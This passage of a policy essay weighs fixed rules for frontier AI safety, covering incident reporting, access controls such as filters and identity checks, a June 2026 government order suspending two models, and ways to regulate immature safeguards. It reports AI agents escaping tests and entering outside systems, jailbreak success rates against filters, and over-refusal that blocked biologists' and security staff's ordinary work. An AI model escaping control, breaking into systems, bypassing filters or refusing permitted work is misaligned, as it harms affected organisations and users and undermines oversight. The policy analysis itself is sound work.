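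Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but OpenAI has said that a model it had never released was chiefly responsible.

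The notice about Medicare appears to have been voluntary. Australia has no dedicated law that makes frontier developers report AI incidents. Its data-breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal information. If the files contained personal information, that duty would have fallen on an Australian agency, which could do nothing until it knew about the intrusion.

The EU duty has produced at least one report, which OpenAI filed after its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a separate incident, the RubyGems attack. The AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious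 an incident must be to require a report.

### What reporting has achieved elsewhere

The best evidence that a reporting law can reduce harm comes from data breaches. American states adopted laws in different years requiring companies to notify people whose personal information had been lost or stolen, so researchers could compare states with and without a law. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumer complaints from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The true effect may have been larger, because notices could also have prompted more victims to complain. However, these laws require companies to warn people who can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, whereas the AI laws require companies to report to an official.

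American aviation has both a mandatory and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and a short list of other events, such as a fire in flight, a mid-air collision, or more than $25,000 of damage to property other than the aircraft. California's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion, which is 40,000 times as high.

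The voluntary system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others, and now receives around 100,000 a year. NASA can't punish anyone, and it removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. No trial has measured how many crashes the system has prevented, but it would have given the United crew's warning a way to reach TWA.

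Incident reporting systems can miss most of the harm they are meant to record. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, compared medical records with hospitals' own incident reports. Staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed US Medicare patients. In most of the other cases, staff had not recognised the event as something they should report. Hospitals also made few changes in response to the reports they did receive.

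### Somebody has to act on the report

An incident report can help prevent the next incident, but only if the recipient, or someone the recipient warns, acts on it.

California's emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that list does not include other developers. If five other companies used the software that OpenAI's agents escaped through, and each had an independent 10% chance of a similar escape before anyone warned it, the chance of at least one repeat would be 41%. Even if the office read OpenAI's report and included it in an anonymised annual summary, the five companies would still not have been warned in time, as TWA was not.

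Arnold and Llerena argue that information about dangers to national security has little value if it stays in a state agency, since the federal government would have to respond. They also criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of risks from internal use. Anthropic's framework would give federal agencies and national laboratories access to incident reports, and Baker Botts notes that the company's draft bill names the Commerce Department as the recipient. Both ideas improve on a state office working alone, but the recipient would need staff who could understand the reports. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended a staff of 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

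Public disclosure is another way to get people to act. Outside researchers quickly analysed what OpenAI published about the July attack, and Arnold and Llerena thought the researchers' questions were invaluable. But some details would help attackers, and companies will write more candidly if their reports stay confidential. Whoever receives a report could keep the full version private and publish a short warning as soon as the developer has fixed the flaw.

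### Why a missing report is hard to find

If a company files nothing, an auditor can't tell whether it had no incidents, failed to notice them or chose not to report them. If incidents occur independently, a developer that averages two reportable incidents a year has a 14% chance of a year without any, and one that averages one every two years has a 61% chance. At an August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local. If the state's first annual summary lists no incidents, it will still be unclear whether companies are complying.

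Companies also find only the incidents they look for. Anthropic discovered its models' three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Without that review, it would have had nothing to report. The Next Web notes that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the takeover of the German wiki.

An auditor can estimate how many incidents a developer leaves unreported by comparing its reports with incidents that outsiders find independently. Suppose the developer reports 20 incidents in a year, outsiders find 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The developer has reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reported the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 50 (20 divided by 0.4). The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. Frontier developers may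 have too few incidents for a reliable estimate, but even two or three unreported cases would justify an investigation.

Auditors could also compare the company's reports with its internal security tickets, which would expose incidents that staff noticed but did not report. An auditor could test whether staff notice incidents at all by staging a harmless escape without telling the monitoring team. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents and protects some whistleblowers. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to report imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

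### A definition an official could apply

California, New York, Illinois and Anthropic now use almost the same definition of a serious incident, but that looks more like copying than agreement. OpenAI has asked California to toughen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena would base the definition on whether the government would learn something new, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure. That is a good goal for a regulator, but it is a principle rather than a fixed rule, and two companies could disagree about what was unexpected.

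A fixed rule should instead follow aviation and list events that people can recognise without estimating catastrophic risk:

- An AI system run by the developer enters a computer system or opens non-public files without the owner's permission.
- A person or an AI system copies unreleased weights to an unauthorised place.
- A model falsifies its logs or disables its monitoring, except in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
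- A model contributes to a death or serious injury.

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents would count under the first item, as would near misses in which a model gets in but does no damage. The developer would send a short notice within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one of these events had occurred. It would also notify the affected organisation. A full report could follow within 60 days, so that engineers would not have to write an analysis while still containing the incident.

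This version does fairly well on the five criteria. Experts strongly support the basic duty, though nobody has surveyed them on this list. The breach-notification study is evidence that reporting can reduce harm, but only indirect evidence for AI. A short notice takes a few hours, and a mistaken one does little damage if the law allows corrections, as SB 53 does. The main risk is that officials will treat a lack of reports as proof of safety. An auditor can easily check the date and content of a filed report but will struggle to find a missing one. The wording should last, because unauthorised access remains recognisable however the model reasons. California's deception clause will probably become outdated sooner, since companies are finding it harder to monitor their models' goals.

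### Too many reports

If the list is too broad, the agency will get more reports than it can investigate. Suppose the first item covered every customer's agent, customers ran 10 million agent tasks a day, and one in a million opened a file it should not have. The agency would receive 3,650 reports a year. If ten were important and the agency could investigate only 200, chosen at random, it would probably find none of the ten. If a narrower rule produced 150 reports, including eight of the important ones, the agency could investigate them all.

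Heavy penalties can make over-reporting worse. The economist Előd Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that large fines for failing to report lead banks to report too much, which makes the reports less informative. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023. New York can fine a frontier developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the definition of an incident is vague, fines that large would encourage companies to report anything doubtful.

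For this reason, the proposed first item covers only AI systems that the developer runs itself, in training, testing or internal work. For customers' agents, developers could report each incident that caused serious harm and give quarterly totals for the rest. The EU code already lets companies combine similar incidents that occur close together. Once the recipient of the reports understands how a type of event happens, it should be able to move that type from individual reports to totals. It should also be able to add new types without waiting for the legislature.

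## Are access controls ready to be a fixed rule?

Access controls are meant to prevent things from going wrong, whereas incident reports come afterwards. In the 2023 survey, restrictions on who can use a model and how were among the most popular measures. Yet Schuett and colleagues put misuse prevention near the abstract end of their scale because they expected the best techniques to change. That expectation fits some access controls much less well than others. Developers rely on five: identity checks, tiers of access, filters, usage monitoring and the power to withdraw a model.

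### How each mechanism works

**Identity checks** establish who a customer is. OpenAI's Daybreak programme lets security professionals use its models with fewer refusals. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, so that a stolen password is not enough to get this access. Ordinary accounts are evidently much easier to open. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes rivals using thousands of fake accounts to copy a model's abilities through distillation.

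**Tiers** give vetted users access to sensitive capabilities. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code. Daybreak Red, for approved organisations, also covers breaking into systems with the owner's permission. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while a specialised model for Red users completed 95%.

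OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as having critical hacking abilities. It planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work first and then extend it to Blue users (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In late November, Blue users still had Astra's standard safeguards, and only Red organisations got fewer refusals.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, and at launch was available only to US organisations.

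**Filters**, or classifiers, check both requests and answers. When a filter stops a request to Fable, one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models answers instead. Anthropic sets the filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary has not reached anything dangerous.

**Usage monitoring** looks for patterns across many conversations that a filter reading one conversation at a time can miss. OpenAI, for example, refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. Monitoring requires records, and Anthropic made customers of Fable 5 let it keep their data for 30 days.

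**Withdrawal** is the last resort. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, for one user or for everybody.

These mechanisms depend on one another. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone with three tries would have a 23% chance of getting past Astra's refusals. If monitoring closed the account after the third try, but the person could open nine more accounts, they would have 30 tries in total and a 93% chance. Banning an account does little good unless an identity check stops the same person from coming back. The calculation covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also uses filters.

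### What filters stop, and whom

The best evidence on filters comes from comparing one model with and without them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) did this using 10,000 test jailbreaks. The filters cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but used about 24% more computing.

Independent tests are less favorable to access controls but also suggest that they help. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from AISI, the British testing body, describes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful answers, in every system tested. But the time AISI's experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. So filters seem to make misuse slower and harder without fully preventing it. They probably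 stop many amateurs, but no one has measured how many attacks they have prevented.

Legitimate users bear much of the burden of access controls. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones. Only about one flagged request in a thousand is dangerous, so a flag alone would be a poor reason to ban a customer or call the police.

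Access controls have affected biologists most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported a new filter that intervened about 85% less often, mostly benefiting people who asked about health or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security staff have also met high refusal rates across frontier models.

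The safeguards also burden people whose work has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. On one coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters, scored 55.8%. Part of that gap may be chance, but Anthropic thinks the safeguards probably lowered Fable's scores.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They too were one model under two levels of safeguards, and only a few partners could use Mythos, for cyber defence. The teiss article *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to the company as saying that the US government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Amazon's researchers then found the jailbreak over which Anthropic refused to withdraw the model.

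The Commerce Department's export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The department said it was worried that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of the models.

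Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic had a commercial reason to argue that a jailbreak alone doesn't justify withdrawing a model, but it is probably right. AISI has found worse jailbreaks than the one Amazon reported in every system it tested, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal would cover all of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku model, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. No outside body has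 published a check of Anthropic's tests.

On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Customers regained access to both models on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, which fell far short of the guarantee against any jailbreak that the White House had first demanded. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and tell them about malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

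#### What the badly drawn rule cost

Customers worldwide lost the models for almost three weeks. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued the government, claiming "existential" harm to its developers in Canada. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which remains a small inconvenience for users.

The directive restricted access by nationality, although the danger came from a flaw in a filter that an American criminal could have exploited just as easily. The department seems to have recognised this. Its letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let all employees of the listed organisations use Mythos 5, including foreign ones, so access by then depended on whether the government had vetted the organisation.

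The directive also covered the wrong product. The jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards, whereas Mythos had fewer safeguards and was already available only to selected partners. Switching Mythos off took a strong defensive tool away from those partners for two weeks. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could also have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

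The legal basis was also shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Export law covers the release of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The department's own rules do not treat merely potential access as a release, which weakens the possible reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model by asking it enough questions. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

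Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the government's worry may still have been legitimate. An official who hears that the filters on the most capable hacking model can be bypassed cannot wait for months of hearings. But an equally fast order could have named the capability at issue, given Anthropic a few days to block it, and exempted vetted users.

### Customer checks in banking and DNA synthesis

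Banks have had to verify their customers for decades, and the results are discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, though this understates what the checks achieve because it leaves out the criminals they deterred. In a better test, *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 incorporation firms in 182 countries, asking each to set up a company that nobody could trace to its owner. International standards required the firms to identify such clients. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. Reminding the firms of the standards made no difference.

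Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because a few of their products could help someone build a pathogen. Since 2009, leading suppliers have voluntarily checked customers and the sequences they order. When MIT researchers tested the system in 2023, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

In both industries a customer whom one firm refuses can try another, so protection is only as strong as the least careful firm's checks. That is a good argument for a legal duty that covers every developer of comparable models. But most of the firms in the shell company study already had rules to follow, and nobody was checking that they did. A regulator could copy the study by sending test applications under invented identities to each developer's restricted tier and counting how many were approved. This would cost little, and it would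 test both whether the developer screens applicants and whether the screening works.

### Models that anyone can download

Access controls protect people only while the restricted ability is hard to get elsewhere. Kimi K2.7, one of the weaker models that found the flaws described in Amazon's report, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. In its 2025 report, AISI estimated that the best open models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A July article in Lawfare argued that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls.

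The benefit *B* in the condition for a worthwhile mandate therefore shrinks as open models catch up, while the burden on biologists and security staff stays the same. A fixed list of blocked topics would eventually deny honest customers help that anyone could get by downloading an open model. So an agency should review the list at least twice a year and remove whatever an open model can already do.

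Models have to be compared with Mythos task by task, because one that matches it at finding a few simple flaws may be far behind at breaking into a hardened system without help.

### Judging the five mechanisms

| Mechanism | Expert agreement | Evidence | Cost if the rule is wrong | Checkability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Strong on the aim, some doubts about feasibility | Mixed, from other industries | Small for a restricted tier, large for all users | High, with test applications | High, if it covers AI agents |
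| Tiers | Strong on restricting use, little on who qualifies | Developers' tests show that they change what users get | Moderate: shut-out researchers and small firms | High for the procedure, low for fairness | High for the duty, low for the list of capabilities |
| Filters | No agreed scale for failures | The best of the five, mostly from developers | Large if too strict | High that one exists, moderate for its effect | Low |
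| Usage monitoring | Common practice, no shared rule on records | Little published | Moderate, mostly to privacy | Moderate | Low for any set retention period |
| Power to withdraw | Wide on having it, little on when to use it | Worked within hours in June | Small for the ability, very large for a bad order | High, through a drill | High for hosted models, none for published weights |

**Identity checks** are ready to be required by law for access to capabilities that a developer withholds from the public. A law could require the developer to verify any person or organisation before giving them such a capability, and to protect their accounts with hardware keys. It should not require checks for every chatbot user, because hundreds of millions of people would have to hand over documents, and the checks would not show what they intend to do. An agency would have to list the capabilities that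 must be restricted, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by withholding nothing.

The procedure for assigning **access tiers** is ready to be a fixed rule. Today the company, or sometimes the government, decides who gets access. When the White House limited GPT-5.6 to partners it had vetted, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to officials "picking the customers". OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk and purpose, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last criterion could easily favour large firms. A rule could require developers to publish their criteria, decide within 30 days, give reasons for a refusal and offer an appeal. Kaplow's argument that rules suit frequent decisions supports such a rule. The law should not name the customers or sort them by nationality.

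**Filters** should for now be governed by a principle, not a fixed rule. A rule that required blocking 99% of dangerous requests would be easy to meet by blocking nearly everything, as Fable 5 did with biology, so it would also need a limit on false alarms. There is no agreement on either number, or on how serious a given jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. An official could check the first of these in a day by giving the same task to weaker models. That check would have been useful on 11 June. The scale would be used to judge the companies writing it, so an agency should approve it before it carries any legal weight.

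A fixed rule on filters could cover disclosure. Developers would tell a regulator how often their filters miss dangerous requests and how often they stop harmless ones, measured with the filters on and off. They would also tell users when a filter has changed an answer. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic describing safeguards in Fable 5 that would make answers worse without notifying the user, to prevent people from using it to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An affected researcher could publish a wrong result and never know why, and an auditor who tested the product from outside would probably miss the safeguard.

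A law on **usage monitoring** should require developers to detect repeated misuse, without setting how long they must keep data. In June, Anthropic defended its 30-day retention requirement as a way to study and limit jailbreaks. By September it had designed a system in which business customers keep the records themselves, and it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until that system was ready. A law that fixed 30 days in June would have blocked the new design, which is better for privacy. But under that design the customer also does any human review by default, which is little help if the customer is the one misusing the model.

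**Withdrawal** is ready to be a fixed rule if the rule covers only the ability to withdraw. A developer should be able to switch off a hosted model, or one of its capabilities, for a single account, a class of users or everyone within a stated number of hours. A yearly drill would prove that it can. In June, Anthropic could switch off access for everyone but could not separate out the users named in the order. A company that can block one capability also gives officials less reason to demand that it withdraw the whole model. A rule on when the government may order a withdrawal has to wait for an agreed measure of danger.

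## What should a regulator do when the criteria disagree?

Most of the candidate rules do well on some criteria and badly on others. In the table, a rule gets 2 for a criterion it meets, 1 for one it partly meets and 0 for one it fails.

| Candidate rule | Expert agreement | Evidence | Low regret | Checkability | Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security: phishing-resistant login | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
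| Weight security: two people approve any copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Weight security: register of copies | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Weight security: outside penetration tests | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Weight security: cap on outgoing data, internal models only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Weight security: encryption during use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Testing, layer 1: a test takes place | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
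| Testing, layer 2: short list of dangers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Testing, layer 3: prescribed method | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Testing, layer 4: result that blocks release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Incident reporting: listed events, within 72 hours | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Access: identity checks for restricted capabilities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Access: fixed procedure for granting access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
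| Access: required success rate for filters | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Access: fixed period for keeping usage records | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Access: ability to withdraw a hosted model | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The scores are rough, and a second assessor could easily move several of them by a point.

### How the criteria combine

A strict test would accept a rule only if it scored 2 on every criterion. Of these 16 rules, only phishing-resistant login would pass. A bare duty to test would fail because the evidence that testing prevents harm is indirect, and incident reporting would fail too. Those duties would produce much of the missing evidence, so a legislature that insisted on the strict test could wait a long time for it. The test also gets harder to pass with each criterion added. A rule with an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent criteria has only a 33% chance of meeting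 them all.

Adding up the scores gives a very different answer. With equal weights and a pass mark of 6, eleven rules pass, including the cap on outgoing data, which experts disagree about. But the ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, the cap scores 6 and encryption during use scores 4. If a legislature gives agreement and evidence three times the weight of the other criteria, encryption scores 10 and the cap scores 8, even though the hardware for encryption is not ready and a mistaken rule could be very expensive.

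Adding up the scores also lets high scores on some criteria make up for failure on another. A rule that scored 2 on four criteria and 0 on checkability would get 8 points, although nobody could enforce it. The total also counts some evidence twice, once directly and again through expert agreement, because experts often agree about a safeguard after seeing the same evidence.

When the criteria disagree, it makes sense to ask what each one is for. Checkability is the only one that every fixed rule must meet, because fixed rules are meant to settle compliance without arguments about what was reasonable. If auditors cannot agree on whether a company complied, the rule works like a vague principle, however precise it sounds. Checkability doesn't have to be perfect. Officials will miss some unreported incidents, but they can still punish companies for the ones they find. A safeguard that fails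 on checkability may still be worth requiring as a principle.

Evidence and low regret can make up for each other, because a cheap rule can meet the condition *qB* > *C* + (1 − *q*)*F* with less evidence than an expensive one. Here *q* is the probability that the safeguard works. Expert agreement matters mainly as a clue to *q*, so it's most useful when there is little direct evidence, and lawmakers can do without it when the direct evidence is good.

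Stability can be traded against the speed of amendment. Suppose a rule brings a benefit of *b* a year while it fits current models and costs *c* a year throughout. Once models outgrow it, it brings no benefit and causes false assurance worth *f* a year. If it fits for *L* years and then takes *R* years to replace, it is worth having when

(*b* − *c*)*L* > (*c* + *f*)*R*

With a benefit of 3 and *c* and *f* both at 1, this reduces to *L* > *R*, meaning the rule has to fit for longer than it takes to replace. A rule that models will outgrow in a year is then worth writing if an agency can replace it in six months, but not if Congress would need three years.

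On this approach, the cap on outgoing data for internal models does better than encryption during use, whatever weights a legislature gives the criteria. An auditor can measure the cap, it costs little for internal models, and an agency could lower it if models shrink. Encryption has enthusiastic expert support, but not enough to make up for its high cost and short useful life.

### Three positions on immature safeguards

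#### Codify now

Some people would write rules now, even with immature methods, because competition pushes companies to drop their own precautions. Their best recent example is Anthropic, which committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that pledge. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it hadn't made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also complained that federal policy now favoured competitiveness over safety, Firstpost reports.

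Kaplan's reason is a good argument for a law, because a law would bind the competitors too, or at least the American ones.

Anthropic did promise more disclosure in exchange, including public roadmaps and risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. The company therefore did not break an unconditional promise, but this also supports the critics' main point that a company can rewrite a voluntary pledge when it becomes burdensome. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in force.

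GovAI notes that company frameworks like this one became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Under a law like Illinois's, a developer that removes a promise from its framework may also reduce its legal duty, unless the law specifies some of what the framework must contain.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and that some people in the industry saw both companies' later pauses in training as a direct result. Companies do sometimes stop without a legal duty, but these pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and each company chose when to start and end its own. The signatories were not relying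 on voluntary restraint either, since they asked for government help.

#### Principles first

Schuett and colleagues would start with principles and make them more specific later. They worry that a detailed rule would discourage developers from inventing better protections, since developers would have to use the prescribed ones anyway. They want to avoid too much detail in voluntary standards as well as in statutes.

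Schuett and colleagues would give regulators investigative powers and considerable discretion to correct companies, and suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. They also name conditions that would favour detailed rules from the start: adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can describe them, people outside the frontier companies can innovate on safety about as well as people inside them, and legal certainty is a key aim. They did not think those conditions held overall when they wrote.

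#### Existing law is enough

President Trump said in September that existing authorities give the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). He has also called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. His administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders.

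Martin Casado holds a more careful version of this view, demanding that governments first understand the marginal risk of AI. Supporters of this view can also cite the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which needed no new statute.

#### Where they disagree about the facts

Much of this disagreement is about facts that somebody could check, such as whether companies keep expensive precautions when a rival is ahead. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence on this because both leading companies paused at around the same time. A company that kept its pause while a competitor released a better model would provide stronger evidence.

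Another question is whether regulators can tell a sound safety plan from one that merely suits the company. If they can't, starting with principles means letting companies regulate themselves. A legislature could test this by giving officials several real plans, including some that outside experts had already found weak, and counting how many of the weak ones they caught.

The positions also differ on timing. Starting with principles works only if good practice matures before models become able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether it will. Waiting is much riskier if the length of tasks models can complete keeps doubling every few months.

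Finally, they disagree about whether existing legal powers cover the danger. The June order stopped the models, but on a doubtful legal basis. US federal law also has no general duty to report AI incidents. The third position is therefore weakest on reporting, since officials can't act on a danger they haven't heard about. It is stronger on pass marks, because supporters of the other two positions can't yet say what number to set.

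### What to do with a rule that fails

#### Fix only the upper layers

A legislature can require a safeguard and specify what it must cover, leaving the method and pass mark to an agency, but the agency may never set them. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A statute can reduce this risk by including a default definition that applies if the agency misses its deadline. The agency then has a reason to finish, and companies that dislike the default have less reason to delay the agency's work.

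#### Make the rule conditional

Under an if-then commitment, a developer must delay releasing or developing a model that has a certain dangerous capability until certain protections are in place. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, gives a worked example. Its author helped develop the idea and has encouraged companies to adopt it.

The "if" in the example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer must reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice from the model and make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain its weights. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or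 even store it.

This approach helps most with the low-regret criterion. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who don't expect them at all can support the same rule, because a developer whose models stay harmless pays for little more than the tests.

However, it depends on deciding whether a model has the capability, and testing methods are one of the weakest parts of the table. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. The primer suggests easier substitutes, such as having a human expert advise novices on a harmless version of the task, then turning the steps where the novices need the most help into questions for the model. A model that does badly on the easier test is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be.

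A rule can use this asymmetry by requiring protections unless the model does badly on an easier test. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the easier test flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the rest. About 37 models would need the protections, instead of the 100 covered by an unconditional rule, and about one in 20 dangerous models would go without them. Several companies reasoned similarly when they added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025.

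Anthropic's abandoned pledge was also an if-then commitment. The primer had anticipated the problem and suggested that early voluntary commitments include an "escape clause" releasing a company if a rival not bound by one came close to overtaking it. A statute doesn't need this clause for domestic rivals, though companies would ask for one to cover foreign rivals. The primer also acknowledges that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. In 2024 it described regulation based on specific commitments as premature, but said that might change in two years or so. The low scores for testing methods and pass marks suggest that this timetable was optimistic.

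#### Require a safety argument

When nobody can specify a good method, the regulator can require the developer to explain why its own method is good enough. The developer, which knows the most about the model, would do this in a safety case, the structured argument that Schuett and colleagues suggest. The law can fix the deadline, the dangers the argument must address and the evidence the developer must attach. An official then has to judge whether the argument is sound, so the requirement is a principle supplemented by some fixed rules.

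A regulator without enough expertise might approve any well-written argument. It could make its job easier by requiring the company to state in advance which observations would show the argument was wrong. If the company says its monitor will catch any unauthorised connection within an hour, an inspector can later look for one the monitor missed.

#### Impose a duty of care

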